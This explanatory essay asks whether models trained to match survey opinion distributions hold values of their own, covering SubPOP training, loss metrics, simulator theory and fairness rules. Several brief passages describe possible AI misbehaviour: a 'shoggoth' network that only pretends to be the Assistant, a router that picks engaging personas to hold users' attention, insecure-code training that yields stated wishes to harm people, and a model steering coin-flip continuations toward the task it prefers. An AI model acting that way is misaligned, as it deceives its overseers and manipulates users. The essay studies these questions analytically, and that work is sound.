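# Whether a language model trained to match human opinion distributions has values of its own

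## How a model is trained to match the spread of human opinion

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a text. Software then draws an answer from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. This variation is mostly a nuisance on questions with a correct answer, but on questions about which people disagree, some researchers train the model until its answers vary as a human population's do. If 60% of American adults support a policy and 40% oppose it, the model should answer "support" in about 60 draws out of 100 and "oppose" in about 40. A model trained this way is a distribution-matched model. Its target distribution is the set of human answer frequencies it learns to reproduce for a given question and population.

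Survey researchers want such models mainly to test a questionnaire before they pay for the real survey. The models also pose a puzzle about values, since it is hard to say what, if anything, a model itself favours when it answers "support" 60 times in 100 because 60% of people do.

One answer is that the model has no first-order values, meaning no standing tendency to favour one side of a substantive question such as whether the death penalty is right. Another is that it has only second-order commitments, which are standing tendencies in how it treats first-order views, such as presenting each in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A third is that the model keeps default values and the training merely hides them. Default values are positions its answers lean towards when the prompt specifies no population or viewpoint, or specifies one only weakly. The training alone does not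 show which answer is right, but it determines much of what each has to explain.

### Pluralism across many answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for aligning AI systems with people who disagree, define the aim under the name of distributional pluralism. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to produce each response as that population is. With x for the question, y for an answer and g for the chosen population, the requirement is

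P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g).

The word "pluralism" also covers two different behaviours. A model with Overton pluralism puts the whole range of reasonable views into one response, while a model with steerable pluralism adopts whatever view the user requests. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton model sets out all three positions. If a user asks a steerable model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it argues from that priority. A distribution-matched model states one position per draw, and over 100 draws it states the three positions about 50, 30 and 20 times. Each draw looks like an ordinary one-sided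 opinion. The pluralism exists only in the frequencies, so asking the model once, as one would usually ask a person, reveals very little.

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no procedure explicitly designed to make a model match the spread of human opinion. They suggested training on survey results, but were unsure how well the effect would generalize to questions outside the training set.

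### From survey results to a training signal

A year later, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did roughly what the roadmap had suggested. They took 3,229 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's recurring survey of US adults, and worked out how the answers split within each of 22 subpopulations, including Southerners, college graduates, Republicans, atheists and people with incomes under $30,000. The resulting dataset, SubPOP, holds about 70,000 pairs of a subpopulation and its answer distribution, including a test set from a different survey. They then fine-tuned pretrained models on it. These models had learned only to predict text and had not been trained as assistants.

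A training step begins with a prompt that specifies the subpopulation through an already answered question. For example, the prompt contains a question about which part of the United States the respondent lives in, a list of regions, and the South as the answer. It then has an instruction to keep that answer in mind, followed by the survey question. One survey question is how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The options run from A, "Very likely", to D, "Very unlikely", with "Refused" as a fifth because the survey records refusals. The prompt ends where the answer letter should come.

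The training software reads the model's predicted distribution directly from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to E as the next piece of text, without sampling repeated answers. It compares these probabilities with the shares of Southerners who gave each answer and computes a loss, a number that increases as the prediction gets worse. It then adjusts the model slightly to lower the loss and moves on to other questions and groups. Suh and colleagues use a technique called low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

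The loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model's:

D(p_human ‖ p_model) = Σ p_human(a) × log [ p_human(a) / p_model(a) ],

where the sum runs over the answer options a. Take a question with two options on which people split 60/40, and a model that gives "support" a probability of 0.9. The loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31. If the model moves to 60/40, both ratios become 1, both logarithms become 0, and the loss vanishes. The table below adds a few other cases. Its last column gives the chance that one draw from the model agrees with one randomly chosen respondent.

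| Model's split, support/oppose | KL loss against a 60/40 target | Chance of agreeing with a random respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 60/40 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 90/10 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 99/1 | 1.18 | 0.598 |
| 100/0 | infinite | 0.60 |

The loss is lowest when the model's distribution is exactly 60/40. If q is the model's probability of "support", the part of the loss that depends on the model is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), and its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6. The slope is positive at q = 0.9, so training lowers q, and negative at q = 0.5, so training raises it. With any number of options, the minimum is still where the two distributions match, because the divergence is zero there and positive everywhere else.

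The last column shows why the choice of loss matters. Rewarding the model for agreeing with individual respondents would push it towards answering "support" every time, since that matches a respondent 60% of the time, while answering in the true proportions matches only 52% of the time. Suh and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on Llama-2-7B. When they trained it to predict only each group's most popular answer, its answers stayed nearly as far from the human distributions as before training. When they repeated each answer in the training data as often as people had given it, the result came close to that of the explicit KL loss. This is expected because minimising forward KL is equivalent to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the individual answers, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Forward KL also forces the model to give some probability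 to every answer that people give, because the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the two distributions are exchanged in the formula, a model can lower its loss by concentrating on some answers and dropping others.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each, can also train a model to match the spread of human opinion. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, score each answer by subtracting its frequency in the model's recent output from its frequency among people. If 60% of people answer "support" and 40% "oppose", but the model answers "support" 90% of the time, each "support" would score −0.3 and each "oppose" +0.3. Training would keep favoring "oppose" until the model's answers matched the 60/40 split.

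Neither procedure uses the meaning of the answers. If the target were 40/60 instead of 60/40, the same calculations would train the same model to match 40/60.

### How close the match gets

To judge the result, Suh and colleagues use Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options one adds up the gaps between the cumulative shares:

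W = Σ | F_human(i) − F_model(i) |,

where F(i) is the share of answers at or below option i. Suppose that people divide 20/50/20/10 over four options from "Very likely" to "Very unlikely". A model that wrongly shifts 30 points from the second option to the first is at a distance of 0.3. If it shifts the same 30 points to the last option, two steps away, the distance is 0.6. KL divergence takes no account of the order of the options, so Wasserstein distance is the better yardstick for opinion scales, although in a side experiment training on either one brought the Wasserstein distance to a similar level.

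The main test set is OpinionQA, about 500 questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled in 2023 from 14 waves of the same Pew panel. They chose questions on which American subpopulations disagree. SubPOP's training questions come from other waves. The pretrained Llama-3-70B, using its best zero-shot prompt (one that names the group but gives no worked examples), had an average distance of 0.138 from the human answers. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.094. Guessing every option equally often gives 0.178. Redrawing respondents at random from the survey's own sample gives a distance of 0.031 from the original result, and no method can reasonably be expected to do better.

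Fine-tuning therefore removed about a third of the distance, or two-fifths of the part that any method could have removed. The remaining distance was still three times the floor. With current training, a "distribution-matched" model matches human opinion only in part, and the match varies by topic. The smaller Llama-2-7B ended at 0.053 on a survey wave about trust in science and at 0.145 on one about guns. The distance also doesn't show the direction of the errors. An average of 0.094 could come from errors that scatter in all directions or from errors that all lean the same way, and this difference matters for the dispute over hidden defaults.

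The improvement carries over to questions and groups outside the training data. On 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution designs and runs, the error of the same Llama-3-70B fell from 0.160 to 0.096, with a floor of 0.033 and a uniform-guess ceiling of 0.208. In Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 47% of the gap between the prompted model's error and the floor for the 22 groups in the training data, and 45% for four age groups that were not in it. The figure was around 30% for some heterogeneous or thinly sampled groups, such as Orthodox Christians and people of "other" race.

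Suh and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned model uses the group named in the prompt or has only learned the national average. They prompted it for one group and compared its answers with those of another. Its errors grew as the gap in education between the two groups widened, much as real disagreement does, and the untrained model showed no such pattern. But when Ma and colleagues applied the same KL objective to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, their results looked more like those of a model that had learned only the average. Overall mismatch fell from 0.169 to 0.0075, but a simple table that assigned every respondent the question's overall distribution scored slightly better, at 0.0071. The correlation between the model's group differences and the human ones also fell, from 0.218 before training to 0.077 after.

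The two set-ups differ in ways that could account for this. Ma and colleagues trained on 174 questions, while SubPOP has over 3,000. Their prompts also described a respondent by up to twelve attributes at once, while SubPOP's prompts name a single group. Still, the result is consistent with the training loss. When groups differ only modestly, a model can achieve most of the possible reduction in loss by predicting the overall average, and with little data it may get no further. The reward-based method kept more of the group structure, with a correlation of 0.329, but its overall fit was looser.

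Existing models can also approximate national opinion distributions without training on opinion data. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has them answer from many generated perspectives at inference time and averages the results.

### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Most of the models that people talk to are instruction-tuned, meaning that after pretraining, their developers trained them further to follow instructions and behave as assistants. Whether a model has had this further training matters a good deal for opinion data, apart from any political lean that chat models may have.

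Pretraining already matches a model to a distribution of sorts. Sorensen and colleagues observe that the pretraining loss encourages a model to give each continuation as often as it occurs in the training text, as in the 60/40 example. The population it matches is whoever wrote that text, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) stresses that nobody curated the text to represent any human population. Instruction tuning doesn't encourage this match and tends to narrow the answers. When Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the distance between Gemma-7B's answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. Nearly all the other models they tried moved in the same direction.

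The SubPOP experiments suggest that the choice of starting model can still affect results after fine-tuning, even when the effect isn't visible on the training questions. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, where lower is better, and the pretrained version scored 0.173. The chat version did much worse than uniform guessing because it put most of its probability on a particular letter whatever the question. After identical fine-tuning, the two were almost level on OpinionQA, at 0.109 and 0.106, but the chat version still did worse on the General Social Survey, at 0.148 against 0.121.

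Instruction-tuned models can be better than pretrained ones at stating how opinion is distributed, which is easy to mistake for distributional pluralism. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. When the models answered in free text as individual interviewees, the pretrained model in each pair came closer to the human spread. When they had to state the percentages outright, the instruction-tuned model usually did better. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, the distances from the human distribution when answering were 0.44 (pretrained) and 0.64 (instruction-tuned), and when stating percentages they were 0.46 and 0.35. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) likewise separates the distribution a model reports from the one that governs its own answers. A model that can report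 that 60% of Americans support a policy may itself answer "support" every time, and it is distribution-matched only if the frequencies of its own answers match the human ones. SubPOP trains the model's own answers, but its loss scores only the choice of a letter, not free text.

Fine-tuning can largely undo the narrowing. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure spread by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a population splits 60/40, that chance is 0.52. If a model splits 90/10, it is 0.82, so the ratio of the model's chance to the population's is about 1.6. Three of the four instruction-tuned models they tested began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training on individual answers from three large surveys, all four came close to 1. They also prove that the difference between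 the model's chance and the population's cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence, so a model with a small enough loss cannot be far from the population's diversity.

The guarantee depends on the loss becoming small on the question being asked, and training on survey data does not by itself ensure that. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that a Tulu 3 model fine-tuned on the World Values Survey showed no variation in its answers to one of the survey's questions, although human respondents' answers varied substantially.

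### What the target leaves open

Somebody has to choose the target distribution before this procedure can be used. SubPOP's prompts always name a subpopulation. For a general assistant whose users name none, Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution should count, and leave the question open. The choice matters even within one country, because a model can match a population overall without matching the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses them. The combined split is 50/50 for both the people and the model, so the model scores perfectly overall despite being badly wrong about both groups. Matching the distribution also means reproducing its cruel views. If 5% of the chosen population holds such a view, the model must give it in 5% of its answers, unless the designers first rule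 it out as unreasonable, a judgement they cannot derive from survey data.

Researchers also don't know the human frequencies exactly. The resampling floor in OpinionQA is 0.012 for white respondents, but 0.089 for Muslims, who make up under 1% of the panel. That is nearly as large as the fine-tuned Llama-3-70B's average error over all groups. A model could fit the recorded Muslim answers perfectly and still be that far from what another sample would have shown. The target also depends on how respondents are weighted. Suh and colleagues weight them so that the totals represent US adults in general, whereas Ma and colleagues count each panel member equally, so the two teams train towards slightly different populations even though they use the same panel. Opinions also change, so a target from 2019 reflects only what people thought that year.

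The loss is computed separately for each question. If 60% of people support one policy and 60% support another, a model can match both figures by drawing each simulated respondent's two answers independently, even if almost everyone who supports one policy also supports the other. This training therefore doesn't require a simulated respondent's answers to fit together as one person's would.

Most important for the dispute about values, surveys cover very little of what people ask a language model. SubPOP's few thousand questions all have short lists of options, and Wu and Bodhwani note that no training method can recover options that nobody offered to respondents. Many open-ended requests have no response frequencies at all. The results on new topics and new groups give some reason to expect a fair approximation on questions close to the surveyed ones. But when no pollster has asked a question,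 there is no measured distribution to reproduce, and the model's answer comes from regularities it learned on the surveyed questions or from tendencies already present in the pretrained weights.

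## The view that such a model has no first-order values

On the simplest account, a model that answers "support" 60 times in 100 when asked about a policy neither supports nor opposes it. The model has only learned how often people give each answer.

The argument for this view is based on the loss, which depends only on the gap between the target frequencies and the model's predictions. Swapping the labels "support" and "oppose" in both leaves the loss unchanged. A model at 55/45 has a loss of 0.005 against a 60/40 target, as does a model at 45/55 against a 40/60 target. Retraining on a population with the opposite majority would therefore reverse the model's answers without raising the loss. If the opposite opinions would have satisfied the objective equally well, the argument goes, then the objective can't have taught the model to hold these ones.

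One objection is that a 60/40 split is a mild leaning towards "support", but the leaning depends on the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues train a single model on all their subpopulations at once. Where two groups have opposite majorities, the loss pushes the same weights to favour one answer when the prompt describes one group and the opposite answer when it describes the other. A defender of the view can therefore treat the 60% as information about a group, and argue that it would be the model's own value only if it stayed the same when the group changed.

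### One respondent's reply

The model may answer in the first person, as in "I support it". When a respondent says this to a polling firm, nobody takes it for the firm's opinion, and the firm hasn't contradicted itself if the next respondent says the opposite. Defenders of the view likewise read each of the model's answers as a draw from a learned population, with "I" referring to whichever respondent was drawn.

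Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a formula for this reading as it applies to pretrained models. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the state of a possible speaker, including that speaker's beliefs, goals and emotions. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The model samples a speaker who fits the conversation so far, then samples something that speaker would say. A prompt with a few demographic facts fits many people, so two independent runs can produce speakers who disagree. Kang and colleagues don't count this as a model error, because each run has sampled a different part of the population the prompt describes.

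The formula describes an ideal case, in which the training text represents human speech and the training has fully converged. To see how close real models come, Kang and colleagues compared seven pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models on five collections of conversations. A model that reproduces the distribution of human replies should assign about the same probability to human replies as to its own. The pretrained models nearly did, but the instruction-tuned models gave their own replies high probability and human replies much lower probability. So the pretrained models roughly match the frequencies of human replies, though this doesn't prove that they do so by representing speakers.

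The comparison with a poll is also imperfect, because a poll reply comes from a person who holds the view it expresses, and the model's reply does not, unless a simulated speaker counts as one.

### Simulators and role play

The best-known account of simulated speakers is janus's *Simulators* (2022), an essay on pretrained models such as GPT-3. It distinguishes the simulator, the network with its learned rule for continuing text, from the simulacra, the characters that appear when the rule runs. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite aims as well as rocks, which have no aims. Nobody attributes the people's aims to the laws.

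According to janus, the network in a clear sense doesn't want what its characters want, since it would simulate a character with opposite goals just as readily. The essay compares using the network as an agent to having an agnostic politician endorse hardline beliefs. He is convincing, but he could argue the other party's case equally well. janus's general claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives. This applies the argument from the loss to whole characters instead of survey answers.

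Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots, again focusing on the underlying pretrained model. A prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as that character would. They find the comparison to an actor slightly misleading, because an actor has studied one part in advance, while a language model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. The range narrows as the conversation goes on.

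Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that has been told to think of an object doesn't choose one. It produces yes-or-no answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. (Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording its object in a hidden monologue.)

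Suppose a model matches a population that splits 60–40 in favor of a policy. If it answers "support" and the user regenerates the answer, it will say "oppose" about 40 times in 100. On the role-play account, the first answer didn't report a view the model already held, just as a model playing twenty questions has no object in mind when the game starts. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". They argue that a chatbot coaxed into making threats is playing a threatening character from its training text rather than revealing a hidden agent with its own agenda.

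It is less certain how far this applies to distribution-matched models. Training on survey answers continues the same kind of objective as pretraining, so a simulator might well remain one. But the training could also make the model stop simulating speakers, because it only needs a frequency for each question and group to get the probability of an answer letter right. The small model that Ma and colleagues trained did slightly worse than a table of overall frequencies, and it looks more like a table than a simulator of speakers.

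Simulators also leave marks on what their characters say, at least when they are ordinary chat models. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran simulated social networks in which five such models played personas taken from Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. They could identify the underlying model from vocabulary and similar features of the posts with 92% accuracy, but the persona with only 33%, which was still 14 times chance. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small played it than when gpt-oss-20b did. A recognisable style isn't a first-order value, since a ghostwriter's turns of phrase may show in every client's speeches, whatever the clients' politics. But the result counts against the idea that a simulator adds nothing of its own to what its characters say.

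### Whether anything beyond the persona has aims

The early simulator account fits a chat assistant less well than a pretrained model, because an assistant mostly speaks as one character. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a newer view in which further training and hidden instructions shape the persona of a helpful assistant, and the model by default works by predicting what that persona would do.

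*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets out a version of this view. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing goals or values to the network, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader attributes ambition to a character in a novel.

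Marks and colleagues also say that training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. For example, models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a desire to harm people. Their explanation is that someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. They don't discuss distribution matching, but their account suggests that if 60 of every 100 examples point to a speaker who supports the policy and 40 to one who opposes it, training on all of them should adjust the mix of speakers without settling on any one.

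They leave open whether anything besides the persona has aims. They call one extreme the operating system view, on which the network is a neutral simulation engine and all goals belong to the characters. A looser version allows for additions such as a content filter. At the other extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so. On the router view, which lies between the two, training builds a simple mechanism that chooses among personas to serve an end none of them has. For instance, if developers rewarded a model for holding users' attention, it might learn to search for whichever persona a given user finds engaging.

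A second, human-like persona might be playing the Assistant, faithfully or not. Or the model might be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant will become corrupt without intending to.

The claim that a distribution-matched model has no first-order values fits best with the operating system view. It could also survive a router, since a mechanism that picked speakers in the right proportions would achieve a low loss, and anything like an aim it had would concern the proportions, not the policy. A shoggoth with opinions about the policy would refute the claim. Marks and colleagues are unsure which picture is right, but they have some evidence against strong forms of the shoggoth view. Outside the chat format, assistants mostly continue text as pretrained models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received an request without chat formatting for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of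 a data file and continued the file.

### The pollster's own opinions

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the network has no values because its training objective favors none. A pollster whose employer pays for accuracy would earn the same if the majority went the other way. She can accurately report a 60/40 split on a policy while personally opposing it, so neither the terms of her pay nor the accuracy of her report shows that she has no opinion.

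A loss that favors neither "support" nor "oppose" can still leave a network with a leaning that shows up outside the survey. The loss scores the model's probabilities on a few thousand survey questions, and two networks could agree on all of them yet differ when a user wants help with a letter to a legislator. If one network slants the letter, its loss doesn't rise, so nothing in the training directly removes the slant. *Simulators* includes a similar reservation. It calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning insofar as the network has actually adopted the objective used to train it.

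Treating the two answers as symmetric also leaves out where training starts. Suppose a pretrained model answers 70/30. Its initial loss is 0.02 against a 60/40 target and 0.19 against a 40/60 target, so matching the second target requires a much larger change from the same weights. The finished models may have equally low losses without being mirror images in everything else they do. The case for hidden defaults depends on whether pretrained models do start with such leanings, which is an empirical question.

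Defenders of this view have a good reply to the pollster comparison. We credit the pollster with an opinion because, outside her work, she votes, argues with her brother and gives money to a campaign, all in ways that reflect the same opinion. If someone had never done anything except deliver survey replies in the correct proportions, it would be hard to say what her secret opposition to the policy consisted in. A model that only ever produced answer letters would be much like her.

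But a model trained to match opinion distributions can usually produce more than answer letters. Evidence of its own values would have to come from behaviour that the loss never scored, such as essays, advice or choices between tasks. A leaning would be more convincing if it pointed the same way in several of these settings and remained when the prompt named a different population. Training a second copy on the reversed target would also help. A slant in the answer letters that reversed in the second copy would have come from the survey data, while one that stayed the same would have some other source.

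The closest existing evidence concerns a chat model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model must work out a dice probability, one of the tasks it most prefers according to Anthropic's analysis. If it lands tails, the model must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result, and the model continues it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The model systematically favored the side that led to the task it preferred across 50 versions of the text, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

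This resembles the pollster's vote, since the preference shows up where the model isn't speaking as the Assistant. It is harder to say what the preference belongs to. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, that it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They didn't test a distribution-matched model. The 50% result is more relevant to one built on pretrained weights, as SubPOP's main models are, but it favours the no-values view only slightly, because a network can reflect the fact that coins are fair and still have a leaning on the death penalty.

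### No values, conflicting values and weak values

Even a model that does nothing but answer polls could still have values. At least three different internal mechanisms could produce the same 60/40 split in its answers.

| What the model has | How an answer comes about | Chance of "support" |
|---|---|---|
| No values | The model reproduces a stored frequency for the question and group | 0.6 |
| Many conflicting values | It draws a speaker; 60% of speakers always support the policy and 40% never do | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
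| Weak values | One mild leaning towards "support" operates on every draw | 0.6 |

Repeating the question doesn't help distinguish the three arrangements because, as long as every draw is fresh, they all give independent answers with the same probability. Each would produce 60 "supports" in 100 draws on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, and any particular run of answers is equally likely under all three.

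A single weak leaning, a population of firm speakers and a stored frequency can be distinguished only when something else changes. Suppose the prompt adds an argument against the policy, strong enough to lower the log-odds of "support" by 1 for anyone who hears it. A single weak leaning would drop from 60% to about 36%. A population of firm speakers, with supporters at 99% and opponents at 1%, would drop only from about 60% to about 59%, provided the argument didn't also change which speakers the model draws. If the model has stored a frequency, the effect can't be predicted without knowing how the surveyed population would react. Another way to distinguish the three is to check whether a model's answers to several questions fit together.

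The simulator accounts do not support an absence of values, since every speaker in Kang and colleagues' mixture has beliefs and goals. The mixture has no owner beyond those speakers. Several philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about whole models. Beckmann and Butlin report that David Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate for a mind, partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to be described coherently, and that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also doubt that beliefs and desires could predict its behaviour.

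Beckmann and Butlin think that the model as it runs in a single conversation is a much better candidate, because its internal processing carries far more information from one word to the next than the transcript records. If they are right, the model running in one conversation might say "support", defend the policy, and hold that value until the conversation ends, while the model running in the next holds the opposite value. The whole model would still favour neither side. SubPOP's training gives almost no chance to observe this, because each exchange ends after one letter.

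## The view that it holds only second-order commitments such as fair representation

On the second-order view, a distribution-matched model resembles a good debate moderator. The moderator doesn't say what she thinks of the death penalty, but her values show when she cuts off a speaker who runs over time or calls on someone who has not yet spoken. On this view, the model likewise takes no side on the death penalty but is committed to representing each side in proportion to how many people hold it.

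The best argument for this view is that if a leaning may not be the model's own because it changes with the group named in the prompt, then a tendency that stays constant across groups should count as its own. To the extent that training succeeds, the model's answers match the distribution of opinion in whichever group is named. By this standard, the model does have a value of its own, which is to represent opinions in proportion to how many people in the group hold them.

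### Three meanings of "second-order"

Philosophers often associate the term "second-order" with Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 paper on freedom of the will discusses desires about one's own desires. For example, an addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. A second-order desire in this sense must be about another desire in the same mind. A model with no first-order values would have no such desire, so "second-order" can't have Frankfurt's meaning in this view.

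Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, uses "second-order" to describe some of the choices people make when they build AI systems. First-order value choices define particular values and how to measure them. Second-order value choices determine who has legitimate authority to make those decisions, and by what process. Under this distinction, training a model on answer frequencies is a first-order choice, because it is one of several ways to put values into a system, while the question of who was entitled to make that choice is second-order.

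A second-order commitment here means a stable tendency in how the model treats other people's first-order views. The model can have one without having desires about its own desires, and this definition leaves open who had the right to install such a tendency.

### One split and three outputs

Researchers disagree about what it means to give each side its fair share. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which had language models judge encyclopaedia articles, defines a neutral article partly as one that presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and doesn't exaggerate fringe views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) treats fair representation of individual voices as paramount, however rare they are. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that the studies comparing models with human opinion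 don't argue that the human distribution is neutral.

Much depends on the rule. Suppose 70% of a population want to keep the death penalty as an option for murder, 25% want to abolish it, and 5% want to make it mandatory for every murder.

A model that answers in proportion gives the three positions in about 70, 25 and 5 of every 100 answers, so a user who asks once will probably hear only the case for keeping the death penalty. Even in ten answers, there is a 60% chance that the mandatory view never appears. Answering in proportion counts every person equally, but it also rests on the assumption that the number of people who hold a view should determine how often others hear it.

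A model that presents every reasonable view gives the same response each time, with equal space for each view. If there are three such views, it writes three passages of equal length, even if the population splits 40/35/25 among them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this reasonable pluralism, after the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people in a free society will always disagree in reasonable ways. The rule gives equal weight to positions rather than people, and it assumes that somebody can say which positions are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, and they warn that equal treatment can make a poorly supported view look as credible as its rivals.

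Ordinary chat models come closer to this rule than to proportion, though not very close. When Fisher and colleagues gave several of them 3,000 prompts about political opinions, GPT-4o presented more than one view 99.3% of the time. But in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues scored eight models on how much of the range of views their responses covered, and the averages were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.

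In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, a model should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it, as long as they think it treats their view fairly among others.

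Stray and colleagues later made the definition precise. For a prompt x and two sides, let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that a response y gets from each side. A response lies on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The chosen response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

y* = argmin over y in P(x) of | s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y) |.

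With three groups, one can use the gap between the highest and the lowest approval. The approval figures in this table are invented.

| Possible response | The 70% (keep) | The 25% (abolish) | The 5% (mandatory) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for keeping it only | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Three passages of equal length | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Two full passages and a short third | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
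| A vague remark that opinions differ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The vague remark has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because every group prefers the response with the short third passage, which wins. If the aim were to please as many people as possible, the one-sided case would win, with a population average of 0.68 against 0.67.

Group sizes don't affect this choice, but they do affect which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a clustering method that picks k positions to represent a population and guarantees representation to any cohesive group that makes up at least 1/k of it. The abolitionists, at 25%, have that guarantee only if k is at least 4, and the 5% group only if k is at least 20. Stray thinks the practical limit could be as low as three to five groups. So maximum equal approval treats a minority generously once it counts as a side, but the smallest group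 in this example might never count as one.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary chat models, with 7,434 participants in the United States and 20 issues that included the death penalty. Each participant gave a position on four issues and rated one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. Responses that GPT 5.4 wrote to a fixed plan, with a short paragraph for each side, were the best available compromise on 60% of the issues. No other type of response was the best on more than 15%. On a scale from 0 to 1, these balanced responses averaged 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side. Responses that GPT 5.4 wrote in favor of only one side received about 0.75 from that side and less than 0.5 from the other.

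Those averages also give a rough estimate of approval for a model that answers in proportion to public opinion. Suppose 70% of people take the conservative side of a two-sided question, and a distribution-matched model can write one-sided responses as well as GPT 5.4. A conservative would get the conservative response 70% of the time, so their average approval would be 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.66. A liberal's would be 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.56. Both figures are lower than those for the balanced response, and the drop is much larger for liberals, who are the minority here.

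This would not trouble a survey researcher, who wants to know how 1,000 people will answer and doesn't need an essay that all of them find fair. Maximum equal approval is meant for a source of information that opposing sides can share. So answering in proportion is the right rule for some purposes, but somebody has to prefer it to the alternatives, because having no opinion about the death penalty doesn't commit a model to it.

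### Whose commitment it is

The developer of a distribution-matched model chose the population, the questions and the rule. In her 2024 talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh lists the decisions that go into pluralistic training: what counts as a value, which population supplies the values, how to measure them and how to resolve conflicts. She observes that developers base these decisions on assumptions about legitimacy that they usually leave unstated.

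In *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility*, Engelmann and Movva (2025) distinguish procedural pluralism, which builds pluralistic principles into the development process, from behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values a model expresses in use. If one engineer chose a target distribution without consulting any of the people in it, the resulting model would have behavioural pluralism but no procedural pluralism.

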